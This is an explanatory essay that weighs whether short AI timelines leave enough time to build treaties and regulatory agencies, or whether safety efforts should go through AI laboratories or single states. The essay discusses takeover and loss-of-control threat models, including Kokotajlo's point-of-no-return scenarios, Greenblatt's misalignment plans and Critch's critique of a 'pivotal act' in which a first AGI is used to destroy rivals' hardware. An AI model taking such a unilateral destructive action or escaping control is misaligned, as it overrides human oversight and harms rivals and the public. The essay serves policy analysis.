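# Short AI timelines and the slowness of institution-building

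## The claim and its terms

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, treaties and company rules meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most of these take a long time to set up, and AI has been improving fast. People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether there is still time to create them and what to do if there isn't.

The claim is that people who want to make AI safer should focus on the AI laboratories (the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most advanced models), or on steps that one company or state can take alone. The reason given is that treaties, regulatory agencies and expert staffs usually take years to build, and very capable AI may arrive before most of them are working.

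The counterclaim is that a crisis shortens those years sharply, in some cases to weeks, so records from quiet times are a poor guide. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that a bad enough AI failure, such as a freeze of the financial markets, would "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". They add that the opportunity passes as attention moves on and interests regroup, and that crisis responses work best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. This second condition lends considerable support to the original claim, since those things have to be built before the crisis. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want governments to start on an international AI agency now.

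Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that legislatures move more slowly than AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a whole country of geniuses. He still concludes that Congress should pass binding rules now, while public worry has made policymakers unusually willing. Others give up on Congress because of the same mismatch in speed, so the mismatch alone can't settle whether to work through Congress.

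### Timelines, lead times and the deadline

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A short timeline is one of about five years or less, such as "an even chance by 2029 of AI that can do any desk job as well as a good professional." The stated level matters as much as the year. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says one common mistake is that forecasters use the same words for very different things. Two people can both give a date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) and have different machines in mind.

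Lead time is the time between starting to build an institution and having it work well enough to do its job. The international standard for managing AI risk took four to five years to develop, even though it is voluntary and has no inspectors to enforce it. That does not include the time companies then needed to adopt it. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls four to five years far too long in the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

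The point of no return is the time after which an institution could no longer prevent the harm it was built to prevent. The idea comes from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) warns against treating the arrival of some very powerful system as the deadline, because the chance to change course may disappear earlier. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, and rivals will soon have their own. It is already too late because there isn't time to convince the rivals of the danger, even though it might be years before any AI controls anything. In another example, AI systems that aren't superhuman earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline over several years,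 in which case the point of no return has no single date.

The point of no return probably also differs between institutions. A treaty that limits the training of dangerous systems loses much of its use once somebody has trained one, but a law on reporting accidents could stay useful for some time after that.

With these terms the claim becomes a comparison of dates. If work on an institution starts at time *s*, its lead time is *L* and its point of no return is *R*, the institution can do its job only if

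*s* + *L* < *R*.

Nobody knows *L* or *R* precisely, so in practice one has to estimate the probability that the inequality holds. A project can be worth doing even if that probability is fairly low. In Ord's arithmetic, the chance of AI coming first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. This matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative, because even half its value would be five times as much. To get from "it may come too late" to "work on something else", one therefore needs a premise about how much good each kind of work does, as well as a short timeline.

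### Working through laboratories, or alone

A lab-centred strategy tries to reduce AI risk mainly by changing what the leading AI companies do, without waiting for new law. One example is persuading them all to run the same safety tests before a release. In a unilateral strategy, one company or state acts without the others' agreement, as when a government cuts off a rival's supply of advanced chips. Each of these examples involves only one of the strategies, but a company that slows its own work while its competitors carry on is following both.

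*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans that require progressively less political will. (Misalignment is the pursuit by an AI system of goals that its developers did not intend.) Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its lead of two to nine months over its rivals, which it uses to work on misalignment. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has a limited share of the computing power. Plan B is therefore unilateral, and Plan C is both unilateral and lab-centred.

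Someone who moves from Plan A to Plan C because a treaty would take too long gives up ten years of safety work for nine months at best. That may still be right if the ten years were never achievable. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead recommends that the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, from 2030 to 2040.

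### Five stages of a response

Much of the disagreement about how fast institutions can move comes from people timing different stages of the response to a new danger. The five stages are attention, decision, legal text, entry into force and working capacity. Timings can differ widely depending on which stage is measured.

Suppose that in January of year 1 a few diplomats start drafting a treaty to create an international inspectorate for large data centres. For six years hardly anyone comes to the meetings. Then, in March of year 7, a runaway AI system shuts down hospitals in several countries. Within a month, heads of government commit to an inspectorate. Their officials return to the old draft, and the states sign it in September. National parliaments finish ratifying it in March of year 9. It then takes until January of year 11 to hire and equip inspectors, argue over which buildings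 they may enter, and complete the first full inspection.

| Stage | Complete when | Date | Time since the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Leaders and the public treat the danger as urgent | March, year 7 | Days |
| Decision | Leaders commit to a particular response | April, year 7 | One month |
| Legal text | States sign the treaty | September, year 7 | Six months |
| Entry into force | Enough states ratify for the treaty to bind them | March, year 9 | Two years |
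| Working capacity | Staff can do the job | January, year 11 | Three years and ten months |

This inspectorate took six months to set up, counting from the accident to the signature, or ten years, counting from the first draft to the first inspection. A minister who asks on the morning after the accident when the inspectors will be ready needs to know the time from the accident until they could start work. That was nearly four years, and it would have been longer without the draft.

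The agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, resembles the middle of this story. Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase them down. According to the recommendations chapter of the Chatham House paper, a complete draft, led by the United States, had been ready for years before political conditions allowed a deal, and having it made the agreement faster. The negotiation looks quick if it is measured from when those conditions changed.

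Real cases may have their delays in different places from the invented one. In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, the AI governance researcher Oliver Guest (2023) estimates how long each stage of an agreement between the United States and China to regulate the training of AI would take. The estimate starts from a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme AI risk is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. Guest estimates that reaching a signature would take about four years from then, with a 90% range of two to eight. Guest expects little delay after the signature, reasoning that frightened governments would start complying at once, and gives a 70% chance that the agreement will be either fully in force or informally mostly followed within six months. Most of the delay is therefore in the negotiation, whereas for the inspectorate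 it came afterwards. Guest concedes that governments that distrust each other may refuse to start complying until they can check on one another, and that the means of checking may be slow to set up.

The stages can also run backwards, as Leicht describes happening to the European Union's AI Act in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. The Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became politically prominent partway through, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials, saw little reason to respect compromises that others had struck for other reasons, and nearly let the law fail. Leicht expects the same of any long negotiation on AI, because governments will change their minds about the technology several times before it ends. If Leicht is right, a burst of attention shortens the lead time of a project that hasn't begun or is nearly finished,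 but can lengthen that of one in the middle. Leicht still thinks narrow agreements can come quickly once a crisis aligns governments' interests.

### What might have to be built

"Institution" covers things as different as a telephone line and a worldwide inspection system. Four types recur in proposals for AI, and they differ in which stages take up their lead time.

A hotline lets governments reach each other quickly in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels for AI, modeled on the Cold War "red phones". Two governments have to want a hotline, and someone has to be available to answer it. Setting one up may not require a new law and takes few new staff, so nearly all the lead time is the time the governments take to decide.

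A disclosure law makes AI developers reveal their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei names three that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. A single state legislature can pass such a law, and the companies do most of the work it requires, but some official still has to be able to understand what they submit.

A licensing agency can stop a product from reaching the market. Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for danger in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse), and the government could block or reverse a release. Writing the law and building the agency's working capacity both look slow. *Insuring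 Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the US government could not assemble a complete oversight regime from powers it already has, so Congress would have to act. The agency would also have to compete for staff with the companies it oversees. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which, by Wilkinson and colleagues' comparison, is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Amodei would also accept private testers whom the government authorises and inspects, which might reduce the number of staff the agency needs to hire.

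A verified treaty limiting training is the most demanding of the four. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of AI training and forbids dangerous research. Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement, and many people expect it to be the main obstacle to such a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot currently accept outside access to its companies' confidential models and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty. Ord is more hopeful. During the Cold War, each side proved that it was scrapping bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them.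 Ord's point is that people find crude methods like this only after thinking about the problem for a long time.

The claim can therefore hold for one of these and fail for another. With two years until the point of no return, a hotline and a disclosure law look feasible, a licensing agency looks doubtful, and a verified treaty would have to match Guest's fastest case just to be signed. With ten years, all four are possible. The feasibility of a hotline and a disclosure law doesn't help the counterclaim much, though, because these two, unlike the other two, cannot stop anybody from building anything.

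Current forecasts fall on both sides of these lead times. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, if that happens this century. Anyone choosing now between spending the next five years on a treaty and taking a job at a laboratory must choose without knowing which of these dates is most accurate.

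## The argument from slow institutions to acting through laboratories or alone

The argument needs five premises to reach its conclusion, but people usually go in a single step from the slowness of institutions to acting through the laboratories.

1. AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will probably exist within about five years.
2. The treaties, agencies and expert staffs that could prevent the catastrophe will take longer than that to build.
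3. An institution that is still unfinished when the danger arrives does little good.
4. A laboratory or a single state can act in the time that remains, and can do enough to lower the risk considerably.
5. Acting in this way does not raise the risk by as much as it lowers it.

Therefore, people who want to reduce the risk should work through the laboratories, or help one actor to act alone.

Premises 1 to 3 establish at most that public institutions will come too late. The case for acting through laboratories or alone also depends on premises 4 and 5, which concern what companies and states can achieve rather than how slowly parliaments move.

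### Who holds which version

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a lab-centred version in 2025 as a plan for an imagined company, Magma, which is at most a few months behind the most advanced developers. Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years. Until AI has made Magma's own software research about three times as fast, Clymer wants the company to build more capable models as quickly as it can. Magma should spend most of its safety budget preparing for later models, because the early ones pose little extreme risk. Clymer expects the benefit near the end of the plan, when AI could speed up safety research. If it made that research ten times as fast for eight months, the result would be more than six years of ordinary progress. Clymer's preferred outcome is still a long pause that the leading developers agree on, and Magma is supposed to argue for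 helpful government regulation in the meantime.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, assumes that if AGI is two or three years away, neither a major international treaty nor bigger legislation in the United States or Britain will come first. Hobbhahn calls this assumption conservative, and it is sensible for planning, since a plan that works without a treaty should also work with one. But it is a poor reason to stop working on treaties, because if everybody plans as though no law is coming, fewer people will work on one.

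Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, distrusts treaties but has some confidence in a single state. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In this view, a government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lead of a few months could settle who dominates militarily. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. Aschenbrenner also doubts domestic regulation. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner grants that it may work if AI develops slowly, but expects the decisive year to be more like fighting a war, with the situation changing every week. Aschenbrenner forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge, the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, and allied democracies will join.

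Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that this will happen, but also recommends it, calling the project the only sane option. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, notes that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial stake in the forecast, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

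This version of the argument rests on doubt about whether two frightened states would cooperate, rather than on the slowness of government in general. Aschenbrenner recalls that in early March 2020 almost nobody in American public life took Covid seriously, and that within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He therefore accepts much of the counterclaim that a frightened state can act very fast.

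Older writing about AI risk contains a more drastic version of the argument. A "pivotal act" is a single action big enough to put the world on a safer course. In the usual example, the first team to build a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) sets out the reasoning in three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. If the first team succeeds but lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe AGI. The first team should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware, for instance with drones that disable computer chips. Critch rejects the last step but reports having met at least a dozen people who meant it seriously.

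An objection to one of these versions may not apply to the others. For example, evidence that China would retaliate against an American superintelligence project has no bearing on a company improving its own safety tests.

### The same premise, a different conclusion

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei accepts premise 1 and much of premise 2, and concludes that the law has to move faster. He compares government to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down the forest. By the end of the essay, he describes the forest as waking up.

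The disagreement is over whether institutions' lead time is fixed. The argument above assumes it is, and so can be subtracted from the time remaining. Amodei thinks evidence, money and public pressure can shorten it, and says Anthropic intends to put substantial money behind its proposals for testing AI models and helping people who lose their jobs. Amodei also worries that the steps governments have begun to take are at least a year behind the technology. The essay is therefore better evidence that someone well informed thinks law is worth the effort than that law can catch up. By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was also calling for pacing, which would lengthen the time available.

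On foreign policy, Amodei is closer to Aschenbrenner. The June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that share advanced chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough that other countries gradually join. So a reader can reject the argument from slow institutions when it is applied to Congress and still accept much of it when it is applied to a treaty with China.

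### Why nobody built the institutions earlier

Amodei writes that people at Anthropic could see for several years where AI was heading. If so, it seems odd that governments did not start building agencies then, when there was more time. A common explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

To avoid a technology's harm, a society has to know about the harm and be able to change the technology, but usually it can do only one of these at a time. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), from the Technology Liberation Front, quotes Collingridge's claim that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this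 later difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it going. Kokotajlo's example of AI systems that earn too much money for anyone to slow them down is an extreme case.

AI in 2023 and 2024 fits the first half. According to Amodei, Anthropic thought that future models might help someone make biological weapons or might act dangerously on their own, but it could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Its own voluntary safety policy had shown that when a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first, hoping that they would produce the evidence needed to write stricter ones.

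In the inequality *s* + *L* < *R*, the dilemma delays the start, *s*, and short timelines make that delay more harmful. With a technology that spreads over thirty years, there may be a decade between the first clear harm and the point of no return. If AI goes from mostly harmless to decisive in two years, a government that waits for clear harm before starting a four-year project cannot finish in time.

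Still, an agency can get much of what it needs without knowing which harm is coming, including engineers, secure computers, and a legal right to ask companies questions. Staff who have learned to test a model for one danger can probably learn to test for another. The dilemma explains well why governments had no detailed safety rules in 2023, but it is much less helpful in explaining why they had so few people who could have written them.

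### When the work began

It is easy to get Premise 2 wrong by counting the whole lead time from today, even when work has already begun. Suppose an agency takes five years to build and dangerous AI is four years away. If officials start now, the agency will be a year late, but if they started two years ago, it will be ready a year early.

Some of the institution-building started earlier. Aschenbrenner points out that during 2023 AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, and Scher and colleagues have published a proposed treaty. A fair comparison would count only the work that remains.

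Earlier work may not have achieved much. It shortens a project only if it completes something the project still needs, and a summit declaration, for example, does not provide trained inspectors. A draft can also become outdated. If it defines dangerous AI by the amount of computing power used in training, and developers then find ways to get the same abilities from much less, someone has to rewrite the definition. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

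The correction is therefore probably large for disclosure and testing within the United States, where legislators can extend existing laws and companies already run tests. It is small for a treaty between the United States and China. Ferguson's observation shows how little the two governments had agreed on by June 2026, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly they could agree after a serious scare.

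### What an unfinished institution can do

Premise 3 assumes that an institution is no use until it is complete. This is true of a few institutions. For example, a ban on training dangerous systems may achieve little while one capable country remains outside it.

Many other institutions provide part of their benefit when only partly built. A reporting law is useful from the first honest report. Twenty good engineers with the legal right to examine the three most powerful models would leave most of the industry unexamined, but they would be examining the models that pose the greatest danger. Even Hobbhahn accepts that some voluntary commitments may become compulsory and that the law may require outside audits.

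One reply is that a partial institution can do harm. Rules that bind only some developers may slow the careful ones and let a careless one overtake them. An understaffed agency may approve a model it lacks the skill to test, and its approval could reassure people who would otherwise stay worried.

The strength of this reply depends on how many developers can build dangerous systems and where they are. If the three leading companies are all in one country and well ahead of everyone else, a national rule covers nearly all the immediate danger, and there is no careless rival for it to help. If a foreign company is a month behind, the reply is strong. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement. It is closest to true for a verified treaty limiting training, the institution people most often have in mind when they say there is no time.

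### What laboratories cannot do by themselves

Premise 4 is about whether the alternative is any quicker. A company can change its own safety tests next week. Progress is harder when safety requires several companies to hold back together, because a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Aschenbrenner thinks the leaders may want to use part of their lead over China to solve safety problems, and notes that the Western laboratories would have to coordinate to do it.

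Antitrust law makes it harder for AI laboratories to agree to slow down. It is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a joint delay of their products looks very much like that. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. It is uncertain how a court would treat a joint pause in AI training, and a company's lawyers may not want to risk a test case.

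A lab-centred strategist can answer that coordination between labs needs very little government. The US Justice Department can already tell companies by letter whether it intends to challenge a plan under antitrust law, and it needs no new statute to do so. Such a letter would not stop a private plaintiff from suing, so Congress might still have to grant an exemption. Companies can also share test methods and warnings without promising to hold anything back. If the strategist is right, what government still has to provide is more like a hotline than a licensing agency, and the lead time is mostly the time someone takes to decide.

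Security is harder. If a rival can steal a model, the care its developer took matters much less. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence without extensive help from American intelligence. Clymer, writing from the company's side, reaches nearly the same conclusion. Security experts told Clymer that preparing the strongest protection requires close work with government agencies, which have spent many years breaking into systems. Clymer adds that this preparation can't wait until the last minute. Clymer's plan is written for a company because governments are too slow, but it includes a project that depends on government and has a long lead time.

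Aschenbrenner's national project also needs lead time. Aschenbrenner wants the government to begin a couple of years before AI starts rapidly improving itself, to leave time to tighten security, brief officials and get the merged laboratory working. The model is the Manhattan Project, which by Aschenbrenner's account began its full-scale effort in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's 1939 letter to the president. A similar delay in starting the next project would use up much of a short timeline.

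Laboratory work may also support public institutions rather than compete with them. When companies test safety standards on themselves, they produce working rules that a government can copy and experienced people it can hire. This would shorten the time needed to get an agency running. It helps less if the companies have designed the standards to be easy to meet.

### Rivals and legitimacy

The case for a pivotal act is weakest at premise 5. Critch replies that even if one safe project is not enough, the first team does not have to stop the others itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate everyone.

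Critch also objects that planning the act does damage in the years before it, even if it never takes place. A company that means to disable its competitors has to hire people who accept that plan. Some staff leave and talk, so competitors learn that the company is willing to destroy their property. They become more frightened and take more risks to build a powerful system first. Inside the company, people begin to suspect new colleagues of disloyalty. If the team does obtain a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anybody can interfere.

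Critch accepts some emergency powers. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware if an AI escapes onto the internet, preferably without explosives, but that the companies building AGI should not be the ones planning to do it.

One of Critch's readers objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, because calling something the United Nations' job is no use without a way to persuade the United Nations to care. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, complained that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than those of getting every major government to act together. Commenters there also pointed out that governments had still not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, two years into a pandemic. Critch answered that they were judging the act apart from the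 intentions that have to come before it.

Events since then partly support both sides. Amodei reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and companies, made AI's power and risks undeniable, and that many policymakers became more open to acting. Critch predicted roughly this process in 2022. But the commenters had asked for a reason to expect a working regulator, and greater openness is still some way from one.

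In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change of course through many smaller acts. This would require more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. Critch concedes that the coordination problems are very hard and that humanity may fail to solve them. The post also quotes, with approval, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI. Yudkowsky observes that nobody has yet named an act that a weak, safe AGI could carry out and that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. If he is right, a team acting alone would have to trust a very powerful system at the time when people know least about whether it is trustworthy.

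For states, the larger worry is provoking a rival. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this the Manhattan Trap. Advocates of an American project say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, China would be rational to see the project as a threat to its existence, and might use force to stop it. Evidence for the advantage is therefore also evidence that racing is dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that describing the race as inevitable helps bring it about, because officials who believe the description will act on it.

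Aschenbrenner could reply that China will want superintelligence whatever Americans write, and that stopping would give China the lead. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that his writing created the race. It is a weaker answer to the Manhattan Trap, because an American project could provoke an attack even if the race was unavoidable.

Legitimacy is a separate problem from retaliation. A team that ended the danger without harming anyone would still have made a decision for everybody without asking them. Some defenders of pivotal acts accept this and say the team should only end the emergency, then leave all larger questions to a broader process. Nobody outside the team could hold it to that. Amodei, who runs one of the companies in question, worries that AI will soon be too capable for either companies or governments to be fully trusted with it, and wants checks on both, but those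 checks are themselves institutions that somebody has to build.

### Would people really sleepwalk into it?

Another objection concerns premise 2. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert revolution, and others expected the world to run short of resources or its computers to fail on 1 January 2000. Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do to break it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, and have some reason to, because "this will probably happen" moves an audience more than "this would happen if nobody did anything."

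Someone who expects institutions to move at the same speed in a year of obvious danger as in quiet years may be making this mistake. Hobbhahn's assumption of no major treaty would be a mild example if read as a forecast.

Schubert also lists the conditions under which people do sleepwalk into disaster. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe beforehand, or seem less pressing than everyday concerns. The people who would have to cooperate may be in conflict, as before the First World War, or each may hope that the others will make the sacrifices. The problem may also be technically harder than it looked. AI on a short timeline comes too fast almost by definition, Schubert names AGI as a possible example of a disaster that is hard to observe beforehand, and the United States and China, which would have to cooperate, are rivals. The bias is therefore a better reason for optimism about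 slow, visible dangers than about AI on a short timeline.

The evidence for the bias is also thin. One commenter said a real test would need a representative sample of predicted disasters, including ones that happened, but Schubert offers only a handful that didn't happen. Another difficulty is that people can act vigorously without building new institutions. Organisations dealt with the year-2000 problem mostly by repairing their own software. Someone who expects AI companies to respond the same way once the danger is plain has a reason to favour the lab-centred strategy.

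### Which timeline to plan for

A question remains about premise 1. Suppose dangerous AI may come within five years but may well take fifteen. Some people argue that one should still work on the short timeline, because it is neglected, the risk is higher, and if it turns out to be wrong there will still be time to work on the longer one.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. Forethought, a research organisation, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the good that a given effort would do if a particular timeline were the true one, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. For work that aims to prevent AI from taking over, the good done is

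*reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover*.

People who favour short timelines usually consider only the first factor. Forethought estimates that the second is 30–50% larger in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. If they also think the 2035 world is twice as likely as the 2027 world, the reduction needed rises to 2.6 to 3 points.

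Forethought describes the note as rough, and its numbers rest on judgments that others will dispute, such as how much worse the future would be under greater Chinese influence. Not all of its conclusions count against the argument. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should concentrate on the short timeline. Money probably achieves more when aimed at somewhat longer timelines, because new organisations need time to use it well. Work on making the future better, given that humans stay in control, probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away.

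The note's most important point for institutions is that longer timelines probably also mean a slower transition once AI begins to automate its own development. Governments would then have more warning, and could use AI systems that people already know how to control to help them decide what to do. With longer timelines, an agency or treaty is therefore more likely to be ready and better able to do its job.

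Leaving the longer timeline for later also works badly for anything with a long lead time, as Forethought notes of some kinds of work. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2035, an institution that takes eight years to build must be started by 2027. Someone who spends the next five years preparing for the short timeline, and then finds that it was wrong, will have only three years left to build the institution.

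## How long treaties have taken to negotiate and enter into force

Premise 2 is that treaties will take longer to establish than the roughly five years that may remain. Political scientists have measured the time from the first proposal or the opening of talks to signature, and most of their averages are about three years. A treaty that took only that long could fit within a short timeline. However, these averages leave out the time after signature, and most also leave out negotiations that failed.

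### From first proposal to signature

*International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements on a wide range of subjects, because hardly anybody had collected such data before. It records how long the negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Nicole Simonelli later used data on 168 agreements to test what makes negotiations take longer. In these data, a negotiation runs from the first written proposal to signature.

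Guest calculated from Simonelli's data that multilateral agreements since 1945 took an average of 2.9 years. Those on security that a great power had proposed took an average of 3.2 years, so a great power's sponsorship doesn't seem to have made security agreements quicker than agreements in general.

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, found that talks on security agreements took longer when an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations made the first proposal than when someone else did. On other subjects, talks were shorter when such an organisation proposed first. Governments would probably treat a limit on AI training as a security matter, which is a mild reason to want the first draft to come from a national government rather than from the UN. The reason is only mild because international organisations may tend to take up the security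 problems that states have already failed to settle among themselves.

Trade agreements have taken similar lengths of time to negotiate. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) covers every preferential trade agreement (a deal that lowers trade barriers between particular countries) that the United States or Canada tried to negotiate between 1980 and 2020. The median negotiation took 18 months. For Canada alone, *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee 2021) reports an average of three years, with a range from two months to more than nine years. A few very long negotiations can raise an average well above the typical case, so the typical agreement in Simonelli's data may also have taken less than 2.9 years.

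Negotiators may be able to save time by giving an agreement an expiry date. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares a random sample of agreements on different subjects and finds that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. States presumably bargain harder over terms that bind them indefinitely. Some of the difference may arise because states put expiry dates on easier deals. Still, a renewable three-year limit on AI training might be much quicker to negotiate than a permanent one, and three years would be very useful if timelines are short.

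### Guest's five reference classes

Guest's study is the most careful attempt to use this record to forecast how long an AI agreement would take. The agreement would ban companies and governments from carrying out training runs that seem likely to produce powerful misaligned systems. Such runs would be identified by signs such as their size, and the agreement would rely on inspectors and on monitoring built into the chips. Guest found the average time for each of five reference classes and weighted the averages by how relevant each class seemed to such an agreement.

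| Reference class | What the clock measures | Weight | Mean (years) | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | Start of formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
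| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **4.54** |

The weighted average is therefore about 4.5 years. (Some early readers saw larger numbers, because Guest had at first pasted in the longest time in each class instead of the mean.)

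One class accounts for much of this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must each make a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which then inspects their nuclear sites. These agreements took 9.4 years on average, and they contribute 1.88 of the 4.54 years despite having only a fifth of the weight. Without them, the average of the other four classes is

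(4.54 − 1.88) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 3.3 years.

The other four means all lie between 2.9 and 3.9 years, so the weighted average depends little on their relative weights and mostly on the weight given to safeguards. Each additional ten percentage points given to safeguards adds about seven months.

It seems better to use 3.3 years as the historical average for reaching a signature, and to leave out the 9.4-year figure for inspection agreements. That figure measures the time to entry into force, while the other four measure the time to signature. Many of the countries involved were also in no hurry, since they had no plans for a bomb and nobody suspected them of any. The 9.4 years is still useful as a warning about how long inspection arrangements can take when nobody is pressing for them. It is the only one of the five figures based entirely on agreements to let inspectors in, and many people expect inspection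 to be the hardest part of an AI treaty.

The other classes have weaknesses too. The "first agreements" class contains only three treaties: SALT I, which limited American and Soviet missiles, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Guest counts some treaties twice, because SALT I also belongs to the arms control class and the great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones. Guest points out that double counting makes the record look less varied than it is, and says the estimates try to allow for this by judgment. None of the measured times includes the months or years of informal work before a formal proposal or the first formal session.

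### From 4.5 years to four

Guest starts counting from the risk awareness moment. Guest prefers this term to the more common "warning shot" because it doesn't assume that one dramatic event causes the concern about AI. An influential person's speech might cause it, or it might build up over several years. Guest thinks it 90% likely that the agreement would need such a moment among the policy elite of the United States or China, and 60% likely that the general public of at least one of them would have to share the concern. Concern in one country might be enough, because that country could offer the other something in return for joining. Guest expects both to become concerned at about the same time, and gives a 70% chance that the Chinese elite would follow the American one within a year. The moment may never come if AI improves too fast for people to change their minds.

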